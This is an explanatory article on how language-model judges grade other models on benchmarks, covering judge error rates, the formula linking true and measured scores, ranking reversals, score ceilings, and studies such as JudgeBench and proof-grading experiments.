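# How language-model judges limit and distort measured AI progress

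## How does one language model grade another?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Much of what the public hears about AI progress is a rise in these scores from one model to the next. On many benchmarks, a second language model, the *judge*, reads each answer from the *evaluated model* and returns a verdict, and an ordinary program adds up the verdicts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave this practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

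The use of language models as judges spread quickly. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* cites a 2023 report from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building on language models, in which judges did 58 per cent of the evaluations on its platform. Public leaderboards also use judges. The testing company Artificial Analysis averages nine benchmarks into an index of model ability. Going by the descriptions in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, judges do some or all of the grading on five of the nine, and those five carry 60 per cent of the weight.

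### Why hand the grading to a model?

A program can grade some answers without a language-model judge. It can check the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question or run code against tests, and Huyen advises developers to grade this way whenever they can. Open-ended answers, such as a summary or a piece of medical advice, are harder to grade because no list could hold every acceptable response. Researchers used to score such texts by counting the words they shared with a stored example (BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known measures), but *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that these counts often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Even short answers can be difficult, since "0.5", "one half" and "50%" may all be right, but a program that compares strings of characters will accept only one of them.

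People can grade all of this, and researchers still check judges against human grades, but human grading is slow and expensive. In Huyen's example, a person may need hours to read a book before grading a summary of it, while a model needs seconds. There is also a lot to grade. GDP.pdf, a benchmark on which models answer questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, and Artificial Analysis has every model attempt every task five times, so each model requires 6,375 verdicts. A judge can also write out reasons for each verdict, which researchers can inspect.

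Early evidence supported replacing human graders with language models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have adopted language-model judges without enough serious scrutiny of four assumptions: that the judges can stand in for people, that they are competent, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Huyen points out that grading gets harder for both human and model judges as the evaluated models improve, since most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's arithmetic but very few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics.

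### A single grading call

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, two chatbots answer a question about the norms of business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-4 judges the answers. A program pastes the question and both answers into a template, which instructs the judge to be impartial, to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the chatbots' names. The judge must first give a short explanation, then a verdict written as the letter A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets. The program sends this text to GPT-4, which replies with a paragraph ending in the letter. The program then stores the letter, which is the only part of the reply used in the score.

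GPT-4 chose answer A as the more detailed and better organised. When the researchers repeated the call with the answers in the opposite order, GPT-4 chose answer B, again for its detail. Zheng and colleagues counted an answer as the winner only if the judge preferred it in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65 per cent of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so 24 per cent of the time.

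Pairwise comparison is one of four common formats:

- An absolute score. The judge reads one answer and rates it, for instance 7 out of 10 for a travel blog post about Hawaii.
- A correct-or-incorrect verdict. The judge reads one answer and accepts or rejects it, for instance rejecting "x = 3" as the solution of an equation.
- A pairwise comparison. The judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie, as with the etiquette question.
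- Grading against a reference answer or a rubric. The judge also receives a stored answer that it must treat as correct, or a list of criteria, for instance "says that each party owns half of the lottery winnings".

A reference answer or rubric can accompany any of the other three, and it can change the score a lot. The lottery criterion comes from *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a legal benchmark with 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items. In the paper's illustration, a judge without the rubric gave 76.5 points out of 80 to an answer about a divorced couple who went on living together. With the rubric, the same answer got 49. Among other things, it had failed to explain why the couple divorced and had left out a relevant article of the Civil Code.

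Pairwise comparisons are better than absolute scores at picking up small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Absolute scores avoid this problem, although Zheng and colleagues expected them to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge changes. Li and colleagues warn that the two methods may disagree, with an answer that scored 5 losing a direct comparison to one that scored 4. They also warn that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

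### From verdicts to a benchmark number

The simplest benchmark number is a mean, either the average rating or the share of answers that the judge accepts. For example, Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions with short, definite answers. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has 46.12 per cent, which means the judge accepted 1,153 of its answers.

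Anyone who grades with a rubric must also decide how to combine its criteria into a score. The headline score for GDP.pdf counts an attempt as a success only if the judge finds that it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 33.2 per cent on this measure. GDP.pdf also has a more lenient score, the average share of criteria that an attempt meets.

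Pairwise verdicts yield a *win rate*, the share of questions on which the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to that of a fixed *baseline model*, usually with a tie counting as half a win. Win rates become awkward once many models play one another, because some face stronger opponents than others. The standard remedy is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each model *m* a strength $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that *m* beats a rival *m′* at

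$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. Two models of equal strength each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger model's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Substituting $u = e^{\xi}$ turns the right-hand side into $u_m/(u_m + u_{m'})$. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes this version as one in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility.

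A fitting program then looks for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, since adding 10 to all of them leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the benchmark's operator has to set one model's strength to a chosen value. GDPval-AA, on which models produce office documents for tasks from 44 occupations, sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Its version of the method also adds a term for the quality of the grader. The arithmetic is the same for human votes and a judge's verdicts. GDPval-AA's verdicts come from three judges, so a *Bradley–Terry strength* on that benchmark describes what those judges prefer.

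### True score and measured score

A judge can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustration in which the judge rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts 30 per cent of incorrect ones. Suppose this judge grades a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
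|---|---|---|---|
| Answer really is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Answer really is wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The *true score*, *b*, is the share of answers that really are correct, here 60 per cent. The *measured score* is the share that the judge accepts, here 66 per cent. The *true positive rate*, *p*, is the probability that the judge accepts a good answer: 54 out of 60, or 0.9. The *true negative rate*, *q*, is the probability that it rejects a bad one: 28 out of 40, or 0.7. (Lee and colleagues use the medical terms, sensitivity and specificity.) One formula joins the four:

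$$\text{measured score} = p\,b + (1-q)(1-b)$$

With the numbers above, the measured score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. The gap between the measured and true scores, here +6 points, is the *judge bias* for this evaluated model. Of the judge's 18 mistakes, 12 raised the score and 6 lowered it, so they partly cancel. *Agreement*, the share of answers on which the judge and a trusted grader give the same verdict, is 82 per cent. Lee and colleagues imagine an extreme case, a judge with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which accepts every answer and so gives every model full marks.

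Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same formula covers win rates. The true score is then the share of comparisons in which people prefer the evaluated model's answer, and the measured score is the share in which the judge prefers it.

A leaderboard publishes only the 66. To fill in the rest of the table, someone has to grade a sample by hand and compare the results with the judge's. Fiedler complains, as do Lee and colleagues, that evaluators commonly report the raw number without using such a comparison to correct it and without a margin of error. Hand grading can be unreliable too, because graders may disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that they agree, or settle their disagreements by some fixed procedure, and treat the outcome as the truth, which may be the only standard available on questions of taste.

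### Dataset, model and judge

Since *p* and *q* enter the formula, the measured score depends on the judge as much as on the evaluated model. In Huyen's example, a team's application scored 90 per cent for coherence last month and scores 92 this month. The application may have improved, or a colleague may have fixed a typo in the judge's instructions and made the judge more lenient. The team can conclude very little from the two extra points unless it knows that the judge and its prompt stayed the same.

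Scores with the same name are not always comparable. Huyen looked at three popular software tools that score "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer sticks to its source, and found that one rates it from 1 to 5, another gives 0 or 1, and the third asks for yes or no. Chehbouni and colleagues found similar differences among research papers that tested judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that human annotators had rated for fluency from 1 to 5. The papers used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and one gave the judge no definition of fluency.

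A complete statement of a result names the dataset, the evaluated model and the judge. For example, Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf benchmark, grades answers with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Artificial Analysis grades them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks are the same, but the two companies also differ in how they give the documents to the evaluated model, and Artificial Analysis states that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

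### Old judges, new models

A benchmark's creators pick a judge from the models available at the time, and the benchmark may then stay in use for years while the evaluated models improve. The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard was still using a version of OpenAI's o3-mini from 31 January 2025 to grade new models such as Sonnet 5.5 in the autumn of 2026. Scale Labs acknowledges that a different judge or prompt could change verdicts on edge cases, such as how precise a number must be, and asks evaluators to document which judge and prompt they used.

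HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, as its judge. Artificial Analysis keeps GPT-4.1 when it runs the benchmark, to match OpenAI's original set-up. Newer benchmarks use newer judges. FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real software projects, uses GPT-6 Luna.

Until August 2026, Artificial Analysis graded its own runs of Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o, even though the exam's questions had been selected partly because GPT-4o could not answer them. The exam's creators had tested candidate questions on several leading models, including GPT-4o, and kept the ones those models got wrong. GPT-4o could still grade the answers because it had a reference answer and only needed to check for a match. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with GPT-5.6 Luna and also replaced the judges on two other benchmarks,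 most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, though the same update also revised a fourth benchmark.

Benchmark maintainers can keep an ageing judge or replace it. Keeping it preserves the comparison with earlier results, but any *p* and *q* that researchers measured in the past apply to the answers of that time, and newer models write different answers. A replacement may well have better values of both, but scores from before and after the switch are no longer on the same scale.

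## How do a judge's errors put a ceiling on the score?

In the simplest case, a judge makes mistakes at the same rates whichever model it grades, so one value of *p* and one of *q* describe it completely. Collecting the terms in *b* then turns the formula for the measured score into a straight line:

$$\text{measured score} = p\,b + (1-q)(1-b) = (1-q) + (p+q-1)\,b$$

A model that gets everything right has *b* = 1 and scores *p*, which is the ceiling. A model can score higher only by luck on a small set of questions. A model that gets everything wrong has *b* = 0 and still scores 1 − *q*. Each extra point of true score adds only *p* + *q* − 1 points to the measured score. If *p* + *q* = 1, the judge accepts bad answers as often as good ones, and the measured score stays the same however good the model is.

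The problem is much older than language models. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) pointed out that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and worked out how to correct the estimate.

### A judge with p = 0.92 and q = 0.80

Suppose that a judge accepts 92 per cent of good answers and rejects 80 per cent of bad ones. The slope of its line is 0.92 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.72. For every 100 answers, it produces these scores:

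| True score | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Measured score | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.0 | 10.0 | 56.0 | +6.0 |
| 70 | 64.4 | 6.0 | 70.4 | +0.4 |
| 90 | 82.8 | 2.0 | 84.8 | −5.2 |
| 100 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | −8.0 |

If the four rows were successive models, the judge would score the early ones too high and the later ones too low, so a true gain of 50 points would look like a gain of 36.

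The bias changes sign where the wrongly accepted answers exactly offset the wrongly rejected ones, that is, where (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) = (1 − *p*)*b*. Solving for *b* gives the crossover:

$$b = \frac{1-q}{2-p-q}$$

For this judge, with *p* = 0.92 and *q* = 0.80, the crossover is 0.20 / 0.28, or about 71 per cent. For the judge that Lee and colleagues use as their example, with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, it is 75 per cent. A model at the crossover gets a score equal to its true accuracy because the judge's two kinds of error cancel out, even though about 11 per cent of the first judge's verdicts at that point are wrong.

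The distortion is worst near the top of the scale. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as its predecessor, raising the true score from 90 to 95. The measured score rises only from 84.8 to 88.4, so the share of answers marked wrong falls from 15.2 per cent to 11.6 per cent, a cut of less than a quarter. About two thirds of the new model's answers marked wrong, or 7.6 in every 100 answers overall, are correct answers that the judge rejected.

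When a model's true score is low, *q* causes most of the error, because nearly every answer is wrong and the judge might accept it. With this judge, a model that truly gets 5 per cent of a very hard exam right would score 23.6 per cent.

Asking more questions does not correct for the judge's errors, because a longer test only narrows the margin of error around the wrong score. Lee and colleagues simulated their judge on 1,000-question tests, running 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true scores. The usual 95 per cent margin of error around the raw score almost never included the true score, except at a few of the 21 values.

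Fiedler measured the slope of the line, *p* + *q* − 1, for real judges on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key supplies the truth. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Across four subjects, the slope ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. Even at 0.67, a true gain of 10 points would show up as less than 7. But the judges had a hard task. They saw the question and the model's reasoning with the final letter removed, and had to decide without the key whether the reasoning led to the right option. A judge that only has to match a short answer against a reference should do better.

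### When the error rates depend on the model

If *p* and *q* are fixed, the measured gap between two models is the true gap times *p* + *q* − 1. A judge that is better than chance therefore shrinks the gap but keeps the models in order. Fiedler's results do not fit this pattern. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points.

| Subject | True lead | Measured by Mistral Large | Measured by Gemma 4 31B |
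|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

Five of the eight measured leads put the wrong model ahead, and one is almost eight times too large. The other two are about right, which Fiedler attributes to luck because the judge's scores for both models were far off by similar amounts in the same direction.

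The clearest failure is in biology, where Gemma 3 answered 76.6 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8 per cent. The judge, Mistral Large, scored them at 69.9 and 82.6, and the 95 per cent interval for the gap lay entirely in Qwen's favour. On the questions that Fiedler set aside to measure the judge's error rates, Mistral Large accepted 98.8 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 per cent of Gemma's, so the two models had different ceilings. If Gemma had answered every question correctly and the judge had kept rejecting its correct answers at the same rate, Gemma would have scored about 75, still below Qwen's 83.

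A judge's error rate can differ between models even when it isn't told which model it is grading, because some kinds of answer are harder to judge and some models write them more often. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing sessions by AI agents that experts labelled as successes or failures. Three judges recognised between 84 and 88 per cent of the successes among the shortest third of sessions, but only between 18 and 48 per cent among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they warn that length alone may not be the cause.

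Suppose, in round numbers, that a judge accepts 85 per cent of short successful sessions and 35 per cent of long ones. One agent completes every task, 80 per cent of them in short sessions. Its *p* is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75, so it scores 75. Another agent also completes every task, but only 40 per cent of them in short sessions, and it scores 55. Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict would widen this gap. If the three verdicts on a session are independent, the acceptance rates become about 94 and 28 per cent, and the gap grows from 20 points to 26. Ameur and colleagues prove that, in general, repeated votes move the judge's accuracy on each session further from one half, raising it where it was above one half and lowering it where it was below.

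The same thing happens with ordinary written answers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on questions that paired a correct answer with a flawed one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote 200 of the flawed answers, which GPT-4o had written, while the questions, the correct answers and the types of error stayed the same. Every judge did worse on the new set, by 17.8 points on average, although an automatic check had rated the flaws as equally subtle. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats uneven reliability across questions and answers as normal. Values of *p* and *q* measured on one model's answers are therefore unreliable estimates for another's.

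### What a high agreement rate leaves open

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, build this into the notation by letting *b*, *p* and *q* all depend on the evaluated model *m*. Their formula for the judge bias subtracts the good answers that the judge rejects from the bad answers that it accepts:

$$\text{JB}(m) = (1-q(m))(1-b(m)) - (1-p(m))\,b(m)$$

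If a judge's bias were the same for every model, the ranking would not change. The ranking is wrong when the bias for the weaker model exceeds the bias for the stronger one by more than the true gap between them. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Mistral Large had a bias of +10.8 points for Qwen and −6.7 for Gemma. That is a difference of 17.5 points, while the true gap between the two models was 4.8.

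Researchers who want to show that a judge is trustworthy usually report its agreement with human graders or an answer key. In the same notation,

$$\text{AG}(m) = b(m)\,p(m) + (1-b(m))\,q(m)$$

The two formulas contain the same errors, but every mistake lowers agreement, while the two kinds of mistake offset each other in the bias. Agreement therefore limits the bias without determining it. Dorner and colleagues show (their Proposition 2) that a judge with agreement *r* can have a bias of as much as 1 − *r* in either direction.

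The proof considers the cases where all the judge's mistakes go in the same direction. Suppose a judge agrees with the truth on 90 answers out of 100. If it accepts every good answer (*p* = 1), its ten mistakes are all bad answers it accepted, and the measured score is 10 points too high. If it rejects every bad answer (*q* = 1), its ten mistakes are all good answers it rejected, and the score is 10 points too low. The first case requires only that at least ten of the 100 answers are bad, and the second that at least ten are good.

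If this judge grades two models with 90 per cent agreement on each, it can rank them in the wrong order. A model with a true score of 80 could lose 10 points while one with a true score of 65 gains 10, giving measured scores of 70 and 75. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 20 points here. Dorner and colleagues cite 85 per cent agreement between judge and experts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended chat questions, and at that level the gap must exceed 30 points. To guarantee the order of leading models that differ by a point or two, the judge would need more than 99 per cent agreement on each.

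This is a worst case. A judge usually makes mistakes in both directions, and they partly cancel out. Lee and colleagues' illustrative judge, grading a model with a true score of 60, has 82 per cent agreement and a bias of 6 points, though the bias could have been as large as 18. But a published agreement rate does not show how the mistakes split, so a reader cannot tell whether 85 per cent agreement is harmless.

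### How a better model can score lower

Dorner and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes a plausible situation in which reversals are guaranteed. The judge has no answer key, so it works out its own answer to each question and marks a model's answer correct if the two match. Each evaluated model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more.

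| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge both right (judge accepts) | 80 | 80 |
| Model right, judge wrong (judge rejects) | 5 | 15 |
| Model and judge both wrong (judge accepts) | 15 | 5 |
| True score | 85 | 95 |
| Measured score | 95 | 85 |

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the judge accepts every mistake that it shares with the model. Each time a model corrects one of those mistakes, it loses a point. In general, its measured score is the judge's accuracy plus the model's error rate, 0.80 + (1 − *b*). A perfect model would score 80, the lowest score any of these models could get, while a copy of the judge would score 100.

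The judge's agreement rate does not reveal the bias. It is 80 per cent for both models, because the judge's verdict is correct exactly when its own answer is. But the judge overstates A's score by 10 points and understates B's by 10, so A appears to lead by 10 points when B is actually ahead by 10.

The reversal can also happen when questions have more than two options. The judge and the model may then choose different wrong answers, so the judge rejects some of the model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. If the judge shares 60 per cent of each model's remaining mistakes, A scores 80 + 9 = 89 and B scores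 80 + 3 = 83, which narrows the gap but leaves the order reversed.

The result depends on the assumption that better models never miss a question the judge gets right. Dorner and colleagues defend this as roughly true, citing earlier research in which more accurate classifiers were also mostly better case by case. Real models violate the assumption often enough to weaken the result. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79 per cent accurate, as the answer key for the ten best models on HELM in July 2024, the ranking was badly out of order but not reversed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows the same tendency in a milder form. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes they shared, and to understate the accuracy of better models, because it could not credit right answers to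 questions it had got wrong.

This pattern is a problem for measuring progress because the newest models are the most likely to be better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, even an ideal statistical correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. However, the judges in both experiments graded from their own knowledge. Giving the judge a correct reference answer removes the mechanism, because the judge no longer has to solve the question.

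### A capped score and a loss of resolution

People use "ceiling" for two different defects, a limit on how high a score can go and a limit on how well a benchmark can distinguish between models. A benchmark can have either defect without much of the other.

Suppose a strict judge, with *p* = 0.80 and *q* = 1, and a lenient judge, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.30, both grade two models whose true scores are 90 and 95. The strict judge gives them 72 and 76. No model can score above 80, so progress seems to have stalled. The lenient judge gives them 97 and 98.5. A perfect model can still reach 100, but the gap between the two models has shrunk to 1.5 points and the benchmark looks solved. The strict judge is better for comparing these models, even though its scores are further from the true ones.

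As long as *p* and *q* are the same for every model, asking more questions can make up for the smaller gap between measured scores, but the number needed rises steeply as the judge makes more errors. Fiedler shows that the sampling variance of a corrected comparison grows as 1/(*p* + *q* − 1)². *Noisy but Valid* (2026), on testing whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit, finds that the test loses power as *p* + *q* − 1 shrinks. With *p* = 0.92 and *q* = 0.80, true scores of 90 and 92 become 84.8 and 86.2, and telling them apart takes roughly three times as many questions as with a perfect judge.

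When a judge treats models differently, extra questions stop helping. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit from 350,000 judgments, most of them ratings from 0 to 5 that nine judges gave to answers from several dozen systems. A *system* here is a model with a particular prompt. Anand splits the variation in the ratings into parts. Call the part due to real differences between systems σ²ₛ, and the part due to particular judges favouring particular systems σ²ₛⱼ. With a single judge, as the number of questions grows without limit, the reliability of the scores approaches

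$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

and never passes it. If one judge happens to like a system's style more than other judges do, another thousand questions will only measure that liking more precisely. Reliability would be 1 if every judge saw the same differences between systems, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8.

For six current judges, the limit on three chat benchmarks was 0.798 for MT-Bench, 0.829 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.918 for Arena-Hard. When Anand added a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate, the MT-Bench limit fell to 0.600, so the limit depends on the choice of judges as much as on the questions.

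Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that a single judge could reliably detect. On MT-Bench, with all nine judges included, it was 0.63 points out of 5 with 30 questions and still 0.54 with the full 80. Anand then collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. All were below the detectable minimum, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. The judge's instructions account for part of the problem. By one measure, MT-Bench's own template and reference answers doubled the judges' ability to separate systems, but they lowered the detectable minimum only slightly.

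Pairwise comparison nearly removed the limit, raising it to 0.986 when Anand asked four judges which of two answers was better, in both orders, though this result rests on only 11 systems. Judges that disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 seem to agree quite well about which of two answers is better. But the calculation compares judges only with one another. If all four preferred longer answers regardless of quality, it would count that shared error as a real difference between systems, and reliability could still be close to 1.

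## Can a judge catch errors in answers it could not have written?

An old judge can grade new models well only if checking an answer is easier than finding one. Sometimes it clearly is. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. If all grading were like this, a judge could reliably grade answers it could not have produced.

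The multiplication is easy to check because the two numbers are all the evidence a checker needs, the check is short, and an answer that passes it is certainly right. Many answers that judges grade fail at least one of these conditions.

### A number, a program and a proof

A judge can check some short numerical answers easily, but has to redo the work to check others. If a model answers that x = 3, the judge can substitute 3 back into the equation. But if a question asks how many ways there are to tile a board and the model answers 1,264, the judge can't tell from the number whether it is right and has to do the counting itself.

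A judge with an answer key doesn't have to work out the answer itself. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check short answers to olympiad problems against a key. On 800 solutions that people had also graded, it accepted 517 of the 525 correct ones and rejected 274 of the 275 wrong ones, so *p* was 0.985 and *q* was 0.996.

A computer can check a program by running it on tests, without anyone understanding the code, although the program may still fail on inputs the tests leave out. A judge that only reads the code has to understand it. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 programming-contest problems for which GPT-4o had written one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write a working program for 37 of the 42 problems, but it reliably picked out GPT-4o's working program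 for only 27.

A long proof in ordinary language is even harder to check. The judge has to follow every step, fill in the steps that the writer left out and confirm that each theorem applies, because one false step anywhere can ruin the argument.

A stricter judge can also reject more valid proofs. Suppose a proof passes only if the judge approves every step. If the judge wrongly objects to one valid step in 100, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40 per cent of valid 50-step proofs, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of grading. A larger share of the accepted proofs were valid, but the judge rejected so many other valid ones that its overall accuracy fell.

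### JudgeBench

The 42 programming problems belong to JudgeBench, a collection of 350 pairs of answers that tests whether judges can tell which answer is correct. The other pairs answer 154 college-level exam questions, 98 reasoning puzzles and 56 competition mathematics problems. Every question came with an answer key or tests, so the labels do not depend on anyone's preferences.

To make the pairs difficult, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, both by GPT-4o, so a judge cannot rely on differences in style between models. One pair contains two equally neat calculations of the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The correct one gives 0.5 bits, while the other gives 0.79 because it treats a limit on the output power as a limit on the signal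 power.

The automatic checker marked some correct answers wrong because their format was unexpected. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers as well, and dropped any that the two graded differently.

Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders and got credit only if its two verdicts together favoured the right answer. A judge that guessed at random but picked the same answer in both orders would score about 50 per cent, while one that guessed separately each time would score 25.

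GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent with a simple prompt and 56.6 per cent with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 per cent with the second prompt. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4 per cent, and o3-mini scored 80.9 per cent on its highest setting. On that setting, o3-mini also got all 42 programming pairs right, overcoming the trouble that earlier judges had with reading code. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later judges could improve on o3-mini's overall score by at most about 19 points.

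### Do good solvers make good judges?

Tan and colleagues also asked four of the models to solve the JudgeBench questions themselves. The table gives the percentage each model got right.

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all questions | Solving, programming | Judging, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
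| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Across all the questions, judging was about as hard as solving, even though a judge only had to choose between two answers. In mathematics, all four models judged better than they solved, while the programming results went the other way. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated, but the comparison covers only four models, and the selection of questions kept GPT-4o's solving score from being very high or very low.

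Other researchers disagree. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zeng and colleagues arguing that the ability to answer questions and the ability to judge answers do not necessarily go together. The paper tests this with 11 judges and 21 tasks. The judges graded single answers, written by three weaker models, as correct or incorrect. At first the results seemed to support Tan and colleagues. Models that solved more questions generally judged better, and every judge did better on questions it could answer itself.

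But much of that second result came from easy questions. When a judge can answer a question, the model it is grading often can too, so "correct" is usually the right verdict, and these judges tended to give that verdict whether or not it was right. Averaged over the main tests, the share of answers they marked correct was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. When a judge could answer a question but the model it was grading had got it wrong, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B graded only around 60 per cent of answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam.

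Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the graded answer was right. For each question, let *G* be 1 if the judge can answer it, *J* be 1 if the judge's verdict is right, and *A* be 1 if the graded answer is correct. With *r* for the ordinary correlation between two of these,

$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

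The result was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. Judges were only slightly better at grading another answer to a question when they could answer that question correctly themselves.

The two findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues compared whole models, while Lin and colleagues looked at single questions within one model. A generally stronger model may well be better at both solving and judging. The format also matters, because a judge's tendency to say "correct" cancels out when it compares two answers but leads to wrong verdicts when it grades one. Solving ability is therefore a rough guide for choosing a judge, but it does not replace measuring *p* and *q*.

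Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer to use as a reference, which raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average. This makes the judge behave much more like the one in Dorner and colleagues' proof, which rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved grading only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly.

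### Seven flawed proofs out of 48

Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to use GPT-5 to grade proofs automatically. They took the two problems they considered hard from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and collected 24 attempts at each by GPT-OSS-120B, a considerably weaker model. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven.

GPT-5's verdicts were 85 per cent accurate, but they would have given GPT-OSS a measured score of 14.6 per cent when its true score was zero. If 5 proofs in every 100 were valid and GPT-5 accepted all of those, at the same error rate it would also accept about 14 of the 95 flawed ones, so nearly three quarters of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. The error rate is uncertain, because a sample of 48 is compatible with anything from about 7 to 27 per cent, and the proofs covered only two problems.

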